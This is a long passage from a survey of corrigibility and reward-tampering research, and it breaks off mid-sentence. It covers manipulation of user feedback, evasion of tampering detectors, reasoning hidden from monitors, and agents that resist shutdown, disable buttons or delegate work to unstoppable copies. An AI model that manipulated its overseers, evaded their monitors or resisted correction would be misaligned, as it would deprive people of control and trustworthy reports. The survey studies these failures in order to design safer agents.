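Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that this kind of remedy can fail even when the diagram correctly shows no incentive. In their mobile game example, a company can sell expensive items by matching a new player against a stronger opponent who carries one. The new player loses, blames the defeat on the item and buys it. To remove the incentive, the company has its program predict purchases as if the match had not changed how the player ranks the items.

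This works if the program can choose between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, but the one with the expensive sword also makes the player overrate it. With the original ranking restored, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheap longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the expensive sword.

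Now replace the flashy sword with an expensive mace. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so someone who loses to it learns how to fight with a mace as well as overrating it. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20 (the prices are invented). The program sees two kinds of case and has to predict the result in a third:

| Opponent | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Price paid |
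|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword fighting | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Mace overrated | 20 |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Original, by assumption | 5 if the ranking decides, 20 if the knowledge decides |

Both predictions in the last row fit everything the program has seen. If it has learned that purchases follow the player's ranking, it has no reason to choose the mace. If it has learned that they follow the player's knowledge, it pushes the mace exactly as before, even with the original ranking restored. The knowledge acts as a proxy for the ranking. If the program picks each opponent half the time, the ranking and the knowledge have one bit of mutual information, the maximum possible. In the example with two swords, the knowledge is always the same, so the mutual information is zero.

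More data of the same kind cannot settle the question, because the data never include a player who learns mace fighting without overrating the mace. This problem differs from that of an agent that gradually learns it influences people, since the program may know from the start that it changes the player's ranking and still misjudge what would happen if it didn't. Armstrong and Gorman expect that a program with a great deal of varied data would eventually see a few mace fighters who don't overrate the weapon, but these players might be very unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose opponents for everybody based on what this artist did.

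Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as proxies for one another. They suggested training the click predictor on users who had each seen only one post, so that its predictions would not include the effects of earlier posts. In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a member of Everitt and Carey's group agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect without any incentive to control it. The group had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because an agent that relies on a proxy can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

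Holtman defended the method in the same discussion but accepted that it has limits. He prefers to say that it "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it, because if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the program chooses. He also doubted that a real company could infer a user's original opinions from their clicks, and pointed out that showing each user a single post would leave much less data for training.

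Holtman's main objection was to the way Armstrong and Gorman drew the game. They left out the arrow from the player's new knowledge to the ranking, as well as other ways a match can affect purchases, such as an opponent stealing possessions that the player then has to replace. Once the designer draws the knowledge as a separate variable, the program can use its original value too. Holtman treats this as a planning world, a deliberately altered model in which the agent chooses its action before carrying it out in the real world. Using the original values of more variables would weaken the incentive further, but it would also make the program less and less able to increase purchases. Holtman remarks that in practice it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

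This answers the example but only part of the objection. If ranking and knowledge are the only routes from the match to the purchase, fixing both makes every opponent equally good in the program's evaluation, leaving it nothing to optimise. If there are other routes, the designer has to find every variable that reflects the player's changed opinion. For an overseer, these could include their mood, what they remember of earlier conversations and what they have told colleagues. The graphical test cannot find a proxy hidden inside a single arrow, and neither the theorem nor Holtman's reply shows how to tell when the list is complete.

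Armstrong and Gorman prefer a counterfactual that has no proxies. They return to Armstrong's 2010 design, in which the agent plans assuming that a random future event will turn out a certain way. Nothing the agent can observe or change today carries information about that event, so no other variable can stand in for it. A person's opinion does have proxies, so a designer who wants to avoid them must find a random event that can serve the same purpose as a real instruction.

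## Learning from human feedback without a reason to steer it (2020 to 2022)

A random event has no proxies, but it carries no information about what people want. Many designs therefore have the agent learn its reward function from people's answers, ratings or corrections while it acts on what it has learned so far. Such an agent can raise its reward by serving people better, but also by influencing their feedback so that it gets an easier goal or a higher rating.

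In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Someone who inspected the conversations of 50 random users would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The experiment shows that this kind of training rewards manipulation where it works, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real people would be vulnerable.

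### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that protect a learning process from the agent. A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the agent's complete history. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment the agent is in, so that the history matters only as evidence about that environment:

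P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is the history and μ is a possible environment. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy does not affect the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. If it is *riggable*, the agent can push this average towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, while success as a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor's, because it is harder to achieve. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

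- If the parents are sure to agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because either parent says "banker" half the time. But it is influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the parents settles it.
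- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a goal by choosing a parent.

When the learning process is riggable, the child will even accept a lower reward under both goals. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gains by choosing a policy that is certain to do worse under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions can lead the agent to make such a choice.

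An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. The goal is still a White win half the time and a Black win the other half, so flipping the switch doesn't rig the process. But the agent flips it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

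Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. In the case of the separate coin tosses, the equivalent process uses odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and if they would disagree, it is half of each. After the mother says "banker", these two possibilities average out to the banker's reward function. The theorem offers little reassurance, because the agent behaves the same way under both processes. The chess player that loses on purpose is equivalent to an agent that cannot influence what it learns, but that learns goals nobody intended.

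A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by asking what people would have said under a fixed default policy π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

For each possible environment, the counterfactual method takes the histories that the default policy would produce and the reward functions that the original process would learn from them. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write a reward function and put it in the envelope itself. If it must instead maximise the reward function that someone would have put there had the agent never been switched on, its own note is no evidence of what that function would have been.

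They tested this on a grid of twelve squares. From the starting square, the money is one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each move lowers the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. An ordinary learner gives each reward function a weight of one half until it has asked a parent.

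| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward for the right career | Reward of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

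The second case most resembles an agent avoiding correction. The ordinary learner can predict that both parents will say "doctor", but as long as it hears from neither, it still credits itself with half the banker's reward and, by its own count, earns 4.9.

Extra feedback doesn't undermine the counterfactual learner, because the learner gains nothing by changing people's answers. However, it has to predict what people would have said under the default policy, and it learns less about this from experience the further its behaviour departs from that policy. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers would have to settle in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The agent would also ignore an overseer who changes their mind because of something it has just done, as the robot ignored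 the museum guard's press.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep people's actual feedback but separate it from the agent's actual behaviour. Their method uses approval, a person's rating of how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent:

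1. draws an action from its policy and carries it out;
2. draws a second action, the query, separately from the same policy;
3. receives a person's rating of the query;
4. makes the query more or less likely in future, according to the rating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that working deserves a rating of 1, and that tampering with the ratings deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If people rate the action the agent has just carried out, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose people rate a separate query instead, and the agent tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 on average to the rating of every query, so working gets 6 and tampering gets 5. Working still gets 1 more than tampering, as it would if the agent never tampered.

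The agent observes a rating of δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the true approval of query k in situation s, and c is a distortion that depends on the action the agent carried out but not on the query. Uesato and colleagues prove that when the agent learns by policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, its average update is the same as with undistorted ratings. For a version based on Q-learning, they prove that the differences between learned values converge to the differences in true approval.

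Both results assume that the distortion is the same for every query. The assumption fails if an action raises people's opinion of that action in particular. Suppose tampering now means persuading people that tampering is good, which adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, a query about tampering gets an average rating of 10p, while a query about working gets 1. Training then favours tampering whenever p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real situations, but suspect that the method could still work if the agent rarely takes such actions to begin with. This is a serious gap for corrigibility, because an agent that persuades its overseers is likely to change their opinion of some actions more than others.

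They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional environment where the agent receives its feedback through the distance between two blocks. The agent can change this feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks. Its task is to collect apples, most worth 1 and a large one worth 10. Instead of a human rater, they used a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards and did not penalise tampering.

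| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradients, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
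| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is a reasonable estimate of accidental tampering. Policy gradients with a separate query matched that rate. But most of the improvement came from using approval with *myopia*, which means optimising only the immediate score. That alone reduced tampering from 78 to 18 percent. The agents that still tampered no longer went looking for the blocks, but moved any they came across on the way to the apples.

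If a penalty leaves the incentive to tamper in place, an agent can learn to tamper without being caught. The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Planning with today's instructions

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* applies to an agent whose overseers can replace its reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. The agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use its own arms to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. If it plans with an accurate model of the terminal, it enters the new function. A fight over the terminal would be worthwhile for the agent even with a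 1 percent chance of winning.

Holtman removes this incentive by separating the planning world, in which the agent chooses its actions, from a *learning world*, which describes how it gathers experience. At each step, the agent:

1. updates its predictions from everything it has observed;
2. reads the current reward function from the terminal;
3. builds a planning world in which this function determines the reward at every future step, whatever anyone later enters;
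4. finds the best plan in that world and carries out its first action in the real one.

In the planning world, entering the enormous reward function earns nothing and making paperclips earns 10, so the agent makes paperclips. If an overseer actually enters a new function, the agent reads it at the next step and plans accordingly. The agent is more responsive than a learner with a fixed default policy because it follows the instruction people give, even if its own behaviour prompted that instruction.

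The agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signals, meaning that replacing them with any others in the planning world would leave its expected utility unchanged. This is because the diagram has no path from the agent's decisions through those signals to its reward. Holtman had earlier built an agent with identical behaviour by adding a balancing term to its reward, following Armstrong's indifference methods. Neither agent has a reason to prepare for a new reward function, even when it can predict the change.

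The indifference covers only the signal, so the agent might still take the terminal apart and use its metal to make more paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent an easier supply of metal nearby. The agent's predictions must also be reasonably accurate, or an action that is harmless in the planning world could damage the terminal in the real one.

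A stranger problem is that the people in the planning world have a terminal that doesn't work, because nothing they enter affects the agent's rewards. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, they ended up attacking the agent for this reason. The real agent might then prepare for an attack that its real overseers, whose terminal works, have no reason to make. More feedback doesn't weaken the agent's indifference to the signal, but it could make this misleading forecast more detailed and influential by giving the agent a more realistic model of people.

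### Scoring only the effects that bypass the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat several of these methods as versions of the rule that an agent should maximise only those effects of its actions that do not pass through a *delicate* part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

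To apply the rule, the designer picks a default action and estimates what would happen to the delicate part, Z, if the agent took it. The designer then sets Z to that value when scoring every other action:

score(a) = E[U | do(a), do(Z = Z under the default action)]

The estimate can come from simulating a trusted default policy, from a rule for how Z normally changes, or from freezing Z at its current value. Decoupled approval fits this scheme if the default policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time. Taylor and Olah's objective also fits, although it mostly concerned single decisions.

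In their first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the score instead treats the person as staying where they are, pushing them doesn't clear the short path in the agent's evaluation, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent uses their new position in its next decision and takes the short path. An overseer might similarly want an agent to respond when its instructions change, but have no reason to change them itself.

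The theorem guarantees that an agent optimal for this score has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part, but not that the agent leaves that part alone. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path. They therefore also require *stability*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, but they have no way to prove that a system is stable. The proxies that Armstrong and Gorman described are one reason it might not be.

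The second test used a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating Z slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

The score is also hard to measure. When effects unfold over more than one time step, a designer cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, and needs a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect. If the delicate part is an overseer's opinions, the simulator would have to predict what that overseer would have thought if the agent had behaved differently.

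### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In the REALab test, myopia reduced tampering more than the separate query did. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), later tested myopia on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to.

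Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It therefore has no reason to set up a deception that would benefit it later. But it still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current step.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on a separate, more thorough set. MONA produced lower scores in training but better code.

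In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but its decisions still depended on nationality, which it had learned to encode in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

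Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so the monitor's reward may not be why it hid its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed that reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone.

Their third experiment used a small grid in which a camera ends the episode when it sees the agent push a box into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

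MONA's protection depends on the kind of feedback people give. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given the rewritten application. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the application's tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Overseers who base their approval on results can therefore bring back the incentive that MONA removes, even if the agent never optimises beyond the current step. If they judge only what they can foresee, the agent is unlikely to learn good strategies that they don't understand, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move that experts first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues considered this limitation unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

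MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step. A model that flatters a user in one reply and immediately gets a high rating would still learn to flatter. In the programming experiment, the agent could also have written code that just listed the answers its tests expected. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for people to judge accurately, which gets harder as agents become able to do more in one step. Uesato and colleagues had similarly argued for separate queries because one high-level action that sets off many smaller ones may be enough to tamper with the feedback.

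## Rewarding the agent for obeying whatever people might want (November 2021)

Most of the designs so far keep an agent from steering its overseers' wishes but give it little reason to help those wishes take effect. Holtman's planner, for example, gains nothing by keeping its input terminal in working order. In November 2021, tailcalled proposed rewarding an agent for being ready to follow whichever of two wishes people turn out to have. The post, *Stop button*, responded to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that it is incredibly hard to make an agent that plans coherently and lets people switch it off, without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into switching it off.

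The proposal uses two interventions on people. For any quantity X, X_s is the value it would have if an intervention made someone try to press the button, and X_f is the value it would have if an intervention kept everyone from trying. B is 1 if a press happens and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise. V is the utility function the designer started with, which may be unsafe. The agent maximises

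B_s + V_f

The first term measures whether the agent would stop if people wanted it to, and the second measures how well it would do its task if they didn't. Both terms count toward the agent's reward, whatever people actually want.

The table applies this rule to the first shutdown example, in which finishing the task is worth 100, shutting down is worth 5 and each kind of interference subtracts 2. B is 100 instead of 1 for a successful stop, to put the two terms on the same scale.

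| Action | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Disable it | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Press it | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| Soothe the overseer | 100 | 98 | 198 |

The agent would lose about half its score by disabling or pressing the button, even if interference carried no penalty. With a fixed reward for shutdown, the safe range shrank as the penalty for interference shrank. The agent also maintains the button. In the earlier example of the decaying wire, maintaining the wire is worth 100 + 99 = 199, and letting it decay is worth 0 + 100 = 100. The 2015 correction term and an intervention on the button itself both led the agent to let the wire decay.

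This difference comes from what each method intervenes on. Armstrong's methods change which goal counts, and Taylor and Olah set the state of the button. tailcalled sets what people want, so the agent can still influence everything between the wish and the shutdown. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an online post that sets the button's state, ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees a press. If someone leaves the button on the floor, the agent doesn't avoid standing on it. By contrast, tailcalled's agent has a reason to help the hand reach the button, because that raises B_s, and to watch where it steps, because an accidental press lowers V_f.

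### Swapping the model of the person

To calculate the two terms, the agent needs a causal model that can simulate the world. The designer must be able to find the variable for "a person wants to press the button" in that model and set it by intervention.

tailcalled suggested building the simulation from two models, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts what people do. They would meet only at people's bodies. The model of the person would receive what the body senses and send back movements. The designer could then swap in a person who wants to press the button, or one who doesn't, and leave the physics as it was.

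In each round of training, the designer runs the same scenario with both kinds of person. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase B in the run where someone wants to press the button, and V in the run where nobody does. Some runs start with people who don't want to press it and switch partway to people who do, so the agent can't tell at the start which kind of run it is in.

The substitute person has to behave like a real one, because if the simulated people always walked calmly up to the button, the agent might not make way for someone who ran up shouting. A commenter complained that the description was too vague to implement even in a simple simulated world. tailcalled answered with a version for a small grid, in which the agent models a person as someone who pursues a reward but often acts at random. The swap gives that person a positive or negative reward for pressing the button.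 tailcalled reported no experiments with either version.

### What scores well

*Stop button* rates fourteen invented scenarios by the two terms. Five of them show most of what the rule rewards:

| Scenario | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly AI does its task well, and people later shut it down with the button | High | High |
| People trust a friendly AI so much that they destroy the button | Low | High |
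| An unfriendly AI prevents a shutdown by turning people into paperclips | Low | High |
| An unfriendly AI stops when people press the button, but its drones go on to kill everyone | High | High |
| Hostile aliens press the button and then conquer humanity | High | Low |

In the first scenario, the shutdown doesn't lower V_f, because V_f measures what the AI would have achieved if nobody had tried to stop it. In the second, even a well-liked AI has a reason to argue for keeping the button, and according to the post, a version where the AI succeeds in persuading people scores high on both terms.

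In the aliens scenario, V_f is low because an intervention on people's wishes doesn't restrain the aliens. The AI does best by guarding the button from the aliens while staying ready to press it for anyone who wants it pressed. But if the aliens tamper with people's brains to make them want a shutdown, the AI presses the button and still scores high on both terms. The rule therefore makes the AI serve people's wishes regardless of how those wishes arose.

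The drone case is the worst in the table. The AI gets the maximum score even though everyone dies, because B records only whether this particular AI stopped.

### Faults the author found

tailcalled listed several faults in the post. The first is intrusive monitoring. Someone on the way to the button might trip and die, so the agent can never be certain of B_s. It has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want a shutdown, and then to press the button for them. If people who want to press succeed 95 percent of the time, a surveillance system that raises this to 99 percent adds 4 to the score in the example and is worth building if it costs less than that. tailcalled didn't think this was terrible, but would have preferred an agent less obsessed with the button.

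The drones illustrate the second fault, which is that the agent has no reason to connect machines it has set in motion to its own button. It may even have a reason to delegate its task. If there is a 1 percent chance that something other than a person will press the button, moving the work to a machine without a button saves about 1 unit of V_f. tailcalled suggested a third term that would penalise the AI's effects on the world in the case where someone presses the button, but had not worked out how to measure those effects.

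A third fault is that the agent has a motive to keep people alive. Dead people can't try to press a button, so the agent protects the living, including from one another. But the rule puts no value on how they live, and tailcalled acknowledged that the agent might keep people alive in a condition worse than death. One commenter imagined pairs of AIs that endlessly press each other's buttons and copy themselves back, while torturing the last people on Earth so that those people always want to stop the AIs. tailcalled replied that B counts only whether this one AI shuts down, so the AI would gain nothing from repeated presses. This addresses the copying but not how the survivors live.

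The agent also has no incentive to please people so that they won't stop it, since it evaluates its plans as though its behaviour had no influence on whether they do. If designers want it to please people, they must write this into V. V may still give the agent reasons to hide bad intentions, for example to win people's trust and get more resources. tailcalled wondered whether a further intervention could make the AI calculate as though everyone trusted it, but noted that trust is harder to define than an attempt to press a button.

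It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Read literally, "nobody tries to press the button" requires all of humanity to agree that the AI may run. Counting only people nearby would leave nobody in charge when the AI is alone.

The discussion also raised the problem of mistakes, since the agent may be unsure whether a person is reaching for the button. If it assigns probability q to people wanting a shutdown, stopping is worth qB and continuing is worth (1 − q)V. If B and V are both 100, it stops once q is above one half. If B is 1 and V is 1,000, it continues until q is above 0.999, and it has a reason to disable anything that might shut it down sooner. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the two values against how bad each kind of error would be.

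Charlie Steiner, another commenter, expected the AI to destroy the button once it was confident that people didn't want to use it. tailcalled accepted that this could happen if training runs were very long. One alternative was to apply the rule to each action separately rather than to the whole policy, so that the agent would always prepare for both wishes. tailcalled thought this would protect the button but might cause other problems.

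### Monday and Tuesday

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, asked in the comments on *Stop button* how the agent could behave properly on two different days. On Monday, people are content, but the agent's prospects have worsened so much that it expects less than 1 from V. A shutdown would now give it more, since B is worth 1, so Soares asked what stops it from frightening people into wanting one. The answer might be that only a wish set by intervention counts, but that would create a problem on Tuesday, when the agent is building a machine to kill everyone and people are desperate to stop it. Their wish comes from what they have seen, not from an intervention, so the agent could disregard it and lock the doors to the button.

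tailcalled answered by describing what training would reward. An intervention sets people's wishes in every simulated run, so frightening them never changes how often the agent meets people who want a shutdown. Training therefore never encourages it to frighten anyone. On Tuesday, locking the doors makes a press impossible, so the agent gets no score from B in runs where people want a shutdown. Training therefore discourages the locks.

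The agent might still learn to lock the doors only when people have an ordinary reason to want a shutdown. To prevent this, tailcalled's training runs have the agent follow its current policy, including any alarming behavior, before the intervention makes people want to shut it down. The agent thus learns to obey people who have good reason to be alarmed. If they already want a shutdown, the intervention changes nothing.

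Soares also pointed out that the agent could build a copy of itself without a button, press its own button and leave the copy to pursue V. This would score well on both terms. tailcalled considered it part of the delegation problem, which the proposal wasn't meant to solve.

Soares didn't want to base a safety argument on what training fails to reward, because abilities that are useful for one purpose can serve another. He observed that evolution selected people for inventiveness and for enjoying sex, and that the two together led people to invent condoms, though evolution never selected for that. Similarly, an agent that learns to investigate its surroundings to make more paperclips might also investigate why people want to stop it. He therefore asked tailcalled to say what the finished agent was supposed to believe and want, separately from how training would produce those beliefs.

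### Which coin did the agent see?

In the simplest model of the agent's beliefs, a coin toss determines whether people will want a shutdown, and therefore whether B or V counts. The agent benefits from learning the result early because it can then stop preparing for the other case. Soares suggested that the agent would frighten people and watch whether they ran for the button, which would mean that B counts, or stayed strangely calm, which would mean that V does.

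This trick works if the intervention acts only when people's behavior would otherwise not match the coin. tailcalled replied that the intervention should always act, and should control both whether and when people try to press the button. They would then go to the button at the same moment whether or not the agent had frightened them, so the agent would learn nothing from their fear. In the post, however, some runs started with ordinary people, who do react to fright. tailcalled corrected this so that every run starts with an intervention already controlling people.

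Switching people's wishes partway through a run caused another difficulty. Soares modelled it with two coin tosses. The first determines what people want at the start. The second happens at some unknown later time, determines what they want from then on, and alone decides which term counts. He supposed that the wait for the second toss has a half-life of one year, so there is only about a 0.6 percent chance that it has happened by the third day. If people want a shutdown that day, the probability that B counts rises only from 50 percent to 50.3 percent, so the agent has a reason to resist and wait for better evidence. After twenty years, the chance that the second toss is still to come is about one in a million, and the agent obeys.

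tailcalled therefore redefined the two cases. V would count only if people never want to press the button, and B would count if they want to at least once. A single wish to press then tells the agent that B counts, so it no longer has a reason to wait.

Soares modelled the new version with one toss that chooses between the two cases. In the case where B counts, further tosses at random times switch people's wish for a shutdown on and off. This time tailcalled could not predict Soares's objection, which was that the agent should pick someone up and scare them. If the latest toss allows that person to want a shutdown, they will show it immediately, and the agent will know that B counts.

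tailcalled doubted that threats would work well, since frightened people might hide their wish until they could act on it safely. Making the button easy to reach would be a better way to find out what they want. But tailcalled conceded that some forms of manipulation might speed things up, such as pretending that the button would soon be out of reach.

### The version that survived

Soares then described an agent whose beliefs imply that frightening people reveals nothing. The agent is certain that the strength of people's wish for a shutdown is a random function of time that its actions cannot affect. Its utility is B if that strength ever rises above a fixed threshold, and V otherwise. The agent has a reason to watch people closely, but none to change their wishes or deceive them about its aims. Soares wrote, "I can't break this one in 30s, which is progress".

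tailcalled found a problem with building the function from an endless series of coin tosses. People would almost certainly want a shutdown at some point, so B would almost certainly count, and the agent should press the button straight away. The distilled version does not require endless tosses, however. A designer could give half the probability to functions that never pass the threshold, which would restore the balance between B and V.

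Soares and his colleagues already knew of a similar design, in which a hidden variable outside the physical world determines whether the agent should stop. Their agent acts on a button press without believing that the press is evidence about this variable. tailcalled's agent believes that a press is evidence, and that its own actions can't cause one. These beliefs give it a reason to keep the button, but Soares thought they also made its picture of the world less accurate and more brittle.

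He remained uncomfortable with an agent that acts on a falsehood, because anyone who knows the truth can bet against it. Suppose the agent believes that people have a 50 percent chance of wanting a shutdown within the hour, whatever it does, but the chance is actually 95 percent if it acts threateningly. A stranger offers it a small fee to act threateningly and bets it, at even odds, that people will then want to shut it down. The agent accepts and loses 90 percent of its stake on average. Agents in earlier counterfactual designs also made bad bets, but this one is worse because the bet rewards it for alarming people. tailcalled gave the example of a $100,000 bet on whether the agent would be able to do something very unsafe and avoid a shutdown.

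tailcalled replied that the false belief is not an arbitrary one. It follows from the objective B_s + V_f, which the designer chose, and the training process that optimises this objective doesn't share the belief. People can therefore predict the agent's behaviour from the objective and the facts, without having to reason from the falsehood. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to specify behaviour, but it doesn't prevent the losses, since the stranger can make the same prediction and profit from it. Soares also doubted that a capable agent would keep the belief once it left training and met people who do react to it, an objection that tailcalled took up in the sequel.

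### Ignoring influence on every other agent

Earlier in 2021, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* had proposed an agent that ignores its influence on everyone's decisions, including its own future ones, and not just on one wish. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. An LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") agent first cuts the last arrow in each path in its causal diagram that leads from its own decision to another decision. It then predicts those other decisions from a fixed prior over its possible actions, regardless of which action it takes.

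One problem in the post shows the intended benefit. An agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or deployed without one. Misbehaving earns 1 in training and ends the game, but earns 4 after deployment. An ordinary agent may therefore behave well at first so that it can misbehave later for the larger reward. The LCDT agent thinks its behaviour can't affect the overseer's decision, so it sees no point in waiting and misbehaves immediately. Its designers prefer this because they can catch the misbehaviour in training.

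The agent loses many useful abilities along with the harmful ones. It won't ask a person to open a door, because it expects the request to have no effect. Holtman added that if a person hands out the rewards, the agent considers every policy equally good. The designers mainly intended LCDT for agents that simulate a person's reasoning. They acknowledged that it works only if the decision-makers in the diagram are labelled correctly. If the agent models a person as a set of mechanical parts, none of them labelled as an agent, it can deceive that person as any other agent could.

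Joe Collman, a commenter, found a contradiction in such an agent's beliefs. Suppose someone is flying a kite, and the agent initially assigns a 10 percent probability to burning it. The person can steer left, steer right or gesture angrily, but only the last option remains if the kite burns. After deciding to burn the kite, the agent must still believe there is a 90 percent chance that the person has all three options. The agent is then nearly certain that the kite no longer exists and also fairly confident that someone is flying it.

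Holtman pictured the person miming with an invisible kite and thought the model could still be usable, though its predictions would be strange. One of LCDT's defenders accepted the contradiction because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, not when it learns about the world. Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it would expect its future self to keep making decisions as before. tailcalled's rule is less drastic because people in its simulations still react normally, except in deciding whether to press the button.

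### Two sub-agents with a veto each

John Wentworth and David Lorell returned to an intervention on the button in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). They split the agent into two sub-agents, which maximise

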